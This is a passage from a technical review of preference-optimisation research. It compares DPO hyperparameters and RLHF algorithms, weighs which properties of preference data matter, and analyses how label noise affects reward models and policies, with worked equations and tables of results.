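Hyperparameter settings can matter more than the choice among these losses. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and $\beta$. They rated the resulting models on the Elo scale, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one will beat the other. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole improvement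 over the fine-tuned model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. Mahadik and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ on both UltraFeedback and a newer dataset, Dolci. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best combination on Dolci was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Someone who tuned on one dataset and reused the settings on the other would have blamed the data for the effects of a badly chosen learning rate. The study used only one seed per setting, so some of the reversal may be chance, but the result is reason enough to distrust a ranking of datasets that uses the same settings for all of them.

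### A ranking that reverses with model size

Li also ran eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not every algorithm at every size. Five of the eight ran at both 1.5 and 7 billion:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 1.5 billion | 7 billion, strict marking | 7 billion, flexible marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
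| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict marking, which accepts only answers in the required format, the ranking of the five algorithms nearly reverses between the small model and the large one. Supervised fine-tuning falls from first to last, and SimPO rises from last to first. A team that chose its algorithm by testing on the small model to save money would have picked the worst one for the large model.

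Part of this reversal comes from how the models formatted their answers. Under flexible marking, which looks for the number wherever it appears, SimPO drops to fourth place, DPO leads, and the spread between the five methods shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7. Format doesn't explain the whole reversal, because supervised fine-tuning still goes from first to last.

At 3 billion parameters, whether supervised fine-tuning appears to help depends on how answers are marked. It raised the starting model's score from 10.7% to 18.0% under strict marking but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% under flexible marking. DPO follows the same pattern.

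Model size may not be the only cause of the reversal. At 7 billion parameters, Li used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The main runs on smaller models updated all the weights. At 3 billion parameters, where Li tried both, LoRA made little difference to the three methods tested. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation, but nobody trained the 7-billion-parameter model with all its weights updated.

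The best method at 1.5 billion parameters was a version of GRPO, which isn't in the table. It reached 58.0%, about 9 points above DPO, by learning from answers generated during training. Li didn't run it on the larger models because it needed two processors per run. Two other versions of GRPO, which differ in whether the loss treats each token or the whole response as a unit and in how it clips updates, reached only 39.6% and 5.2%. Details of the loss made a far larger difference among these online methods than most of the changes to DPO did.

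The differences between algorithms were much smaller outside GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 0.5 points on three tests of general reasoning. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the trained task. But on the general tests, no method moved the average more than 0.3 points from the untrained model's. The algorithms may look alike there only because training had little effect, and datasets that had little effect would look alike for the same reason.

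Li uses these results to rank what matters: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the broad type of training, 9 for online versus offline learning and 1 for the loss. The 1-point figure excludes SimPO and seems inconsistent with ORPO's 4-point lead. The ranking omits data because every run used the same set of GSM8K problems. Li still advises developers to invest in better data before new losses, which may be good advice, but the study didn't test it.

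### A wider field of algorithms

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader comparison, with more than 3,500 training runs on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The title page gives the number of algorithms as 17, but the table of win rates lists 18. Each algorithm was tuned to the same extent, over three settings with three values each. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A larger Gemma model then judged each trained model's responses against those of the fine-tuned starting model.

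| Win rate over the starting model (%) | Summarising | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, run online | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 |

REINFORCE is a much older and simpler relative of PPO, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. The deep Q-network, a method known from Atari games, left the model worse than it was with no training. Scores on summarising differ by 40 points across all the algorithms, but by only 7 among the top five. Few teams would consider a deep Q-network for this job, and few would now choose the dataset that lowered Tülu 2's score by more than 5 points.

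The order within the top group is unreliable. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so chance can move it by about 6 points in either direction, and Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at only 70%. IPO's fall from 69% to 51% between tasks is too large to dismiss as chance or judge error. It is a strong example of an algorithm's effect depending on the task, since IPO and DPO tied on one task and differed by 18 points on the other.

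PPO's poor result contradicts Ivison and colleagues, who found that it beat DPO on every dataset they tried. One difference that could explain this is that Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, so it learned from newly generated responses, as PPO does. They also tuned only PPO's learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, which may not be enough for an algorithm with so many parts.

Otherwise, the controlled comparisons mostly agree that several competent methods perform similarly once each is fairly tuned, and that their ranking changes with the task and model size. None of the later studies repeats the 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues, who trained the same model on several preference datasets, using more than one algorithm on each, and ran the same tests on the results. The direct evidence that data matters more than the algorithm therefore still rests largely on ten training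 runs with a model based on Llama 2.

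## Which properties of preference data matter?

A ranking of whole datasets can't explain why one beats another, because datasets differ in their responses, labels, prompts and size all at once. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama and a Qwen model on five public datasets, using DPO with the same settings. The best was TuluDPO, the preference data behind Tülu 3, which raised the Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0. The worst for Llama was Code-Preference-Pairs, with an average of 50.2. But Code-Preference-Pairs had the best score of the five on HumanEval, a programming test (70.7, up from 57.9), and the worst on a set of school science questions (45.1, down from 55.0).

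To find out which properties are responsible, researchers have to vary them separately.

### The preferred response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, and they derive a reason from the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be how often response $y$ appears as the preferred response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the loss is

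$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, its weight grows by a factor of 4 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 1,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained policy reproduces the preferred responses.

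Rejected responses affect the trained policy only through the ratio of how often text appears among preferred responses to how often it appears among rejected ones. If the rejected responses in two datasets differ only in text that hardly ever appears among the preferred ones, the ratio for that text is close to zero in both, so the two trained policies are nearly the same. Making bad responses even worse therefore has little effect on the policy.

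A second argument concerns a version of DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, all pairs get about the same weight. The downward pushes on the rejected responses then cancel on average, because pushing down each response exactly as often as the policy writes it leaves the probabilities unchanged. This makes the training roughly equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When Pan and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same preferred responses.

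For their main experiment, they collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked each set of five with a reward model, and built a separate dataset for each combination they tested. The model was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The last column averages the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and four tests of knowledge, maths, truthfulness and instruction following.

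| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |

Raising the quality of the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while lowering the quality of the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. The gap was smaller on the five-benchmark average, where the gains were 4.4 and 2.3 points.

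A better preferred response also widens the gap to the rejected one, so this table can't fully separate the effect of quality from that of contrast. A further experiment separated the two. With the gap held roughly constant, better preferred responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. With identical preferred responses, a wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4. The changes in quality and gap weren't equally large, but quality still had the larger effect after correcting for this. Each additional point of reward added between 2.3 and 4.0 benchmark points when it improved the preferred response, and less than 1 when it only widened the gap. A reward model defined quality here and an LLM judge scored AlpacaEval 2, so some of the effect may come from shared biases.

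### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training a model on responses worse than its own can work very well. If the preferred responses set the limit, such training should be useless or harmful. They started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Pan and colleagues. The original Tülu 3 recipe samples responses from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had a small model write every preferred response and an even smaller one write every rejected response, without checking which was better.

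| Preferred over rejected | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Average of Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The first row of pairs is the most surprising, because the model gained 2.1 points even though the preferred responses came from a model that scored 11.4 points lower. Simply imitating weak responses makes a model worse. Geng and colleagues found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferred responses from a weakened UltraFeedback lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

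Their explanation is that the model learns from the difference between the two responses, the "delta", and can continue in that direction beyond both of them. In a toy experiment, a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response was trained to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Afterwards it averaged 81.1. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses instead reduced the average to 4.4, and DPO with the preference reversed reduced it to 1.1.

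Pan and colleagues' own formula allows a model to write much better responses than the preferred ones in its data, though they think it unreasonable to expect this. Suppose the numbers of headings in the preferred and rejected responses followed bell curves of equal width, centred on three and two. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ would grow by a constant factor with every extra heading, so it would not peak at three. The same experiment also limits another of their theorems, that DPO can't change the probability of a good response missing from the data. The data contained no response with 81 headings, but a real network uses the same weights for all its text, so training on some responses changes the probability of others.

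Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Suppose the student's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the correct direction, which makes the student right about 70% of the time. Its two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, so they are right about 60% and 53% of the time. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the correct direction, even though both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference is error, but with many dimensions it rarely lines up with the student's errors. The student therefore very probably improves, provided training stops before it learns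 the teachers' mistakes.

The quality gap between preferred and rejected responses doesn't fully determine the results either. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairs of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between preferred and rejected responses widened to about 0.55, then levelled off. Better preferred responses helped until they reached the level of the model being trained, but hardly helped after that. Two datasets made the model worse, even though they had some of the best responses. One paired the 72-billion-parameter model's responses with the 32-billion model's, and the other paired them with the 14-billion model's. During training on them, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid text better than its own.

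The two studies' findings on contrast may be compatible. If contrast stops helping beyond some threshold, Pan and colleagues may have varied it mostly above that threshold, though the two teams measured it on different scales. The studies do disagree about whether preferred responses much better than the model's own bring further gains. The choice of benchmark may explain some of this, since scores in Pan and colleagues' experiment changed far more on AlpacaEval 2 than on the other tests. But training the same checkpoint on the weak Qwen pairs raised its AlpacaEval 2 score to 36.1, about as high as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got with their best responses. Excellent preferred responses can evidently produce a good result, but a team that can't afford them can also get one from weak pairs.

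### Selecting pairs by reward margin

Many teams can't commission new responses, so they select pairs from the data they have. Two popular rules use the reward margin, which is the difference in reward between the two responses. One keeps pairs with a large margin according to a reward model, because the preferred response is then clearly better. The other keeps pairs with a small margin according to the policy's own implicit reward, because the policy doesn't yet distinguish the two responses. Often one rule would keep a pair that the other would discard. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine the two rules.

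1. Score both responses with a reward model $r$ and take the absolute difference. This is the margin that the policy should end up with.
2. Compute the policy's implicit reward $\hat r$ for both responses and take the absolute difference. DPO's implicit reward is zero for everything before training, so Huang and colleagues use the one from SimPO, which is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token.
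3. Subtract the second margin from the first:

$$M = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| \;-\; |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|$$

4. Rank all pairs by $M$ and train on the highest.

The absolute values in the second term protect against errors by the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored the wrong answer to a question 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy scored it 5.5 points below. Without absolute values, the pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the bad label would rank at the top. With them, it scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3. However, the formula also discards pairs on which the reward model is right and the policy is confidently wrong.

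A Llama model trained on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, scored 2.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 higher on ArenaHard than one trained on a random 40%. A Gemma model gained 6.2 and 7.1 points. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had the model generate extra prompts and responses, then picked 30,000 pairs from the resulting data. The model scored 2.3 and 3.4 points higher when trained on these than on about 60,000 pairs built from all the UltraFeedback prompts.

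Pairs with a small margin in step 2 may also help a model keep its general skills. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, studied which pairs erode those skills during DPO. They sorted pairs by the difference in average log-probability per token under the reference model, which is the same quantity as in step 2 apart from the factor $\beta$. Training on the group with the smallest differences lowered general ability by 0.08 points, and the loss rose steadily to 0.84 points by the fourth group. The gain in preference accuracy showed no such trend.

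Kim and colleagues found a similar risk in pairs of very unequal length. DPO sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so if training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a preferred response of 300 tokens gains 3 and a rejected one of 100 tokens gains 1. The loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

### Size and curation

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that, for most datasets and tasks, training a reward model on more preference pairs didn't improve its score on RewardBench, and sometimes lowered it. RewardBench checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The paper compared models trained on varying amounts of data from four datasets. A model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

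Relevance probably explains much of this. SafeRLHF did best on safety questions at every size, UltraFeedback on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning. More data did help on new examples from the same source. Doubling SafeRLHF raised accuracy on these examples by between 2.4% and 4.7%, the largest gain of the four datasets. Shen and colleagues also tested contrast by selecting pairs whose responses differed most in content. This often helped their smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

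In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) go further and report no link between performance and either the amount or the quality of the data. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 5,240 pairs and scored it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives marks out of 10 for answers to 80 two-turn questions. To lower the quality, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. With labels from GPT-4 Turbo, the model scored 6.99 with no pairs swapped and 7.08 with half swapped.

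This result can't be taken at face value, because once half the labels are wrong, they contain no information about which response is better. Either the model's small gain over its starting score of 6.75 had nothing to do with the labels, or MT-Bench couldn't detect the damage. The paper's appendix suggests that the small dataset was the problem. On UltraFeedback, with 61,000 pairs, the score fell from 7.23 to 6.40 when half the pairs were swapped and to 5.93 when three-quarters were. The finding about quantity holds up better, since training on a quarter of UltraFeedback gave a slightly higher score, 7.38, than training on all of it.

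Removing bad pairs may help more than adding extra pairs of the same kind. Djuhera and colleagues scored the responses in their five datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores agreed with the labels on only 70–80% of pairs, though some of the disagreements must be due to errors in its scores. They then built a dataset called UltraMix from all five by keeping pairs with well-written prompts, useful types of task and labels that matched the reward model's scores. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but models trained on it do better on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality alone or by reward alone wasn't enough.

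*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines curation with scale, training a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million public ones. In the first stage, people checked labels under a protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code run. Language models labelled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs and looked for similar ones, adding more where the model was wrong or less confident. The team added eight pairs for a wrong prediction, four for a correct one made with 60% confidence, and one for a correct one made with 90% confidence. This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the first-stage reward models and language models filtered and relabelled the remaining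 tens of millions without human help.

The result is good evidence that data matters more than algorithms in reward modelling, because Liu and colleagues used only the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Their 3-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.2, averaged 77.1 on seven benchmarks. An earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, built on the closely related Llama 3.1, averaged 69.1, so neither size nor a newer base model is likely to explain the gain. They also compared several published reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and none of those with a modified loss had a better average than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

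### Prompts

Some prompts teach a model very little, whatever the labels, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. "Are you an AI assistant?" is one example. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this by sampling five responses to each prompt, using a reward model to predict the probability that each response would beat each of the others, and taking the variance of those probabilities. The variance is zero if every probability is 0.5 and approaches 0.25 as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance, so a prompt with an eighth of the variance has half the maximum update.

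Guo and colleagues found that training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance usually worked better than training on a random half, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. In a separate test using UltraFeedback's original response pairs and labels, training on the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. That lead could be chance, but it suggests that a tenth of the prompts can do about as well as all of them. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that test as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so we can't tell from this result how much human labelling the method would save.

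The evidence on variety and difficulty is thinner. Djuhera and colleagues note that most prompts in their five datasets are of medium or high difficulty, and suggest that this makes for stronger training. Since all five are alike in this respect, comparing them can't test the idea. A larger share of one subject also doesn't guarantee better results in it. Maths makes up 29% of the ORPO dataset (not to be confused with the loss of the same name) and 17% of TuluDPO. Both models scored higher on GSM8K when trained on ORPO, but higher on the harder MATH benchmark when trained on TuluDPO.

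In reinforcement learning, prompts also matter because the reward model has to score whatever the policy writes in reply. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) chose their data on this basis in *Rufus-Air*, which describes a recent recipe from Amazon. They trained a 106-billion-parameter open model in eight stages. The last stage, RLHF, used GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the reward model. They considered prompts from three public datasets and scored the existing responses in each.

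| Source of prompts | Usable pairs | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Average length of preferred response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

HelpSteer3 does well on most of the standards above, with varied tasks and the widest gap between preferred and rejected responses, but the reward model couldn't reliably score replies to its complex prompts. During training, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts that contained many detailed instructions or required tools also failed because the reward model couldn't score the replies reliably. The team chose HH-RLHF instead, although its responses are by far the shortest and lowest-scoring. It still had to remove examples with empty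 or broken responses first, because training on the unfiltered prompts had damaged coding and instruction following.

With the filtered prompts, the model's win rate on the second version of ArenaHard rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. Chang and colleagues describe the failed runs but give no scores for them. The training did not use HH-RLHF's own responses or labels.

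## How noisy are preference labels, and what does the noise cost?

Two people who compare the same pair of responses often disagree. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates from early RLHF work of 76% for summaries and 73% for the general instructions used for InstructGPT, where random guessing would give 50%. How much this matters for training depends on why people disagree. Random mistakes increase the number of labels needed, shared biases train the model toward the wrong target, and some disagreements aren't errors.

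### From agreement to error rates

An agreement rate isn't an accuracy, since two labellers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose that each labeller independently matches the majority view with probability $a$. Two of them agree if both match it or both miss it:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

Each label then matches the majority view about 84% of the time. An agreement rate of 76% gives 86%.

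The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which makes 84% the most optimistic estimate of label accuracy. At the other extreme, all labellers pick the better response on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest. Two labellers would then also agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but each would pick the better response only 73% of the time. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with any error rate from 16% to 27%.

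Much of the disagreement is about whether one response is better at all. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the verdicts of trained in-house experts and annotators hired from the general public on 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, only one group judged the responses tied. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 77%.

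The same paper reports that an AI annotator based on GPT-4 agreed with the experts only 64% of the time on 85 pairs, which were picked mainly because the experts and the outside annotators had disagreed on them. On the same pairs, it agreed with the outside annotators only 44% of the time, so the 64% figure doesn't show that AI labels are worse than those from the outside annotators.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects noise rates from earlier studies, where the noise rate is the share of labels that differ from a reference such as an expert's judgement. On MT-Bench questions, the rates are 19–37% for people and 15–34% for LLM judges. For reward models, they range from 21% to 37% across four datasets.

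Estimates for whole datasets vary far more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's high-confidence predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
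| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These rates probably don't measure how many pairs are mislabeled. The analysis appears to treat each response as a separate example, since it counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of pairs. The preference labels in HH-RLHF and SHP show only which of two responses won. A mediocre response can win one comparison and lose another, so a classifier that sees one response at a time will contradict many correct labels. The three datasets with low rates also contain annotators' ratings of individual responses, which suit the method better.

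Even for UltraFeedback, the estimated noise rate depends on the method. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) checked 8,000 of its pairs with a Skywork reward model, which disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, nearly four times the share that Cleanlab flagged. Neither number is a true error rate, because the classifier and the reward model also make mistakes.

### What random errors cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful labeller prefers the first response, and suppose that each label then flips with probability $e$. The first response wins if the labeller preferred it and the label didn't flip, or if the labeller preferred the other and the label did flip:

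$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If 73% of careful labellers prefer the courteous draft to the brusque reply and 20% of labels flip, the draft wins 64% of recorded comparisons. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to its lead:

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

The lead shrinks but does not reverse as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Guessing has the same effect. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and guesses at random on the others. An annotator who guesses on 40% of pairs has a flip rate of 20%, because half the guesses are right.

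A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Chance error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so at a flip rate of $e$ the same certainty takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that a policy with $d$ parameters, trained on $n$ pairs with a loss that corrects for the flips, has a shortfall in reward of at most order $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, which implies the same factor. The proof assumes a simple form of policy, good coverage and a known flip rate.

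*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the worse response sometimes wins by chance. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones, even though no simulated labeller made a mistake. The results still followed the same mathematical trend as without noise, though less tightly. The paper's theory predicts that the trend holds with noisy labels only after more comparisons.

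Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias that labellers share. Suppose 45% of careful readers would prefer the longer of two answers, but a habit of rewarding length raises the recorded share to 55%. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 points, so the result is still in doubt. With 10,000, it falls to half a point, and the wrong conclusion looks certain. Persuasive but incorrect answers can cause the same kind of error.

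Shared bias can push noise past the 50% limit. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's labels with the task's reward on two datasets from a simulated robotic hand. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases on one dataset and 55% on the other. Guessing would give about 50%, so these people may have been judging something other than what the reward measures. Training a model on more labels like these would only reinforce the wrong order.

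### Why reward models tolerate noise better than policies

Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four datasets and trained four kinds of reward model, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on test pairs. Their performance on RewardBench held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) likewise reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model declined gradually under random noise, and that its performance on safety questions held up well.

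In the worst case, a Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% of its accuracy after the flips. At that rate, a model that was right on 70% of pairs before the flips would be right on about 55% afterwards, when guessing would get 50%. Most of the other combinations kept more than 90% of their accuracy.

Label noise seems to harm trained policies more. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts or continue dialogues, and sampled pairs of its responses. They labelled the pairs using an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, and added known amounts of noise to the labels. They then trained the policy with DPO and measured how often the gold reward model scored its responses higher than those of the fine-tuned model.

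Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Flipping labels at random, making close calls less reliable, and adding errors to the gold scores were about equally harmful at the same noise rate.

The two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while a policy also responds to the size of the gap. Shen and colleagues saw the gaps shrink: as they flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted preferences moved towards 50%. A simple case shows what this does to a policy. Suppose that there are only two possible responses, equally likely at first, and that the noiseless label always favours the better one. With unlimited data, the learned reward gap is $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$,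 and DPO multiplies the odds of the better response by $\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{1/\beta}$. Gao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$, which gives:

| Flip rate | Reward model ranks the pair correctly | Learned reward gap | Policy writes the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2.2 | 99% |
| 20% | Yes | 1.4 | 94% |
| 30% | Yes | 0.8 | 84% |
| 40% | Yes | 0.4 | 69% |
| 45% | Yes | 0.2 | 60% |
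| 50% | Undecided | 0 | 50% |

The reward model stays perfectly accurate up to the limit, while the policy gets worse slowly at first and then quickly, much as in the experiment. Real training has many responses and limited data, so its numbers should differ from these.

This also suggests that part of the damage comes from how the KL penalty is set. Noise shrinks the reward gaps, so the penalty holds the policy back more than the developer intended. In the two-response case, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.3 brings the policy at 30% noise back to 94%. Gao and colleagues instead tried a stronger penalty and found that it generally didn't help and sometimes made things worse. With limited data, lowering $\beta$ is risky because it amplifies the errors in the learned rewards along with the useful differences.

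### Labels that record no preference

Everything so far assumes that a correct label exists and that noise hides it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that sometimes there is no preference to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. They call such answers non-attitudes. Other judgements are real but formed on the spot, and change with the wording or with what the person notices first.

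Ghafouri and colleagues searched RLHF data for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same text more than once on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One PRISM participant saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

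They classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical text in PRISM and judged 57% of those inconsistent ratings (not of all labels) to be non-attitudes.

If non-attitudes were random, they would only raise the number of labels needed. Ghafouri and colleagues found a bias in PluriHarms, which is worse. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

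This is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that a fifth of preference labels are meaningless. Removing people from a small panel changes some majorities by chance. The scale may also partly explain the link between inconsistency and leniency, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. And a person whose ratings of a greeting range from 10 to 100 might still choose reliably between a good reply and a bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences in many comparisons where the quality clearly differs, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators in this way improves a reward model.

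More broadly, they complain that researchers have refined the algorithms that process human feedback while hardly checking whether the feedback measures anything. This is close to the bottleneck claim, but fixing the problem would require developers to repeat some questions and vary the wording, whereas most now just collect more pairs.

### Disagreement over values

Two careful people can also disagree because they want different things. If 60% of users prefer brief answers, 40% prefer detailed ones, and every label records the user's actual preference, two random users agree only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Label noise is a difference between a label and the judgement it should record, so none of this disagreement is noise, and training the labellers better would not reduce it.

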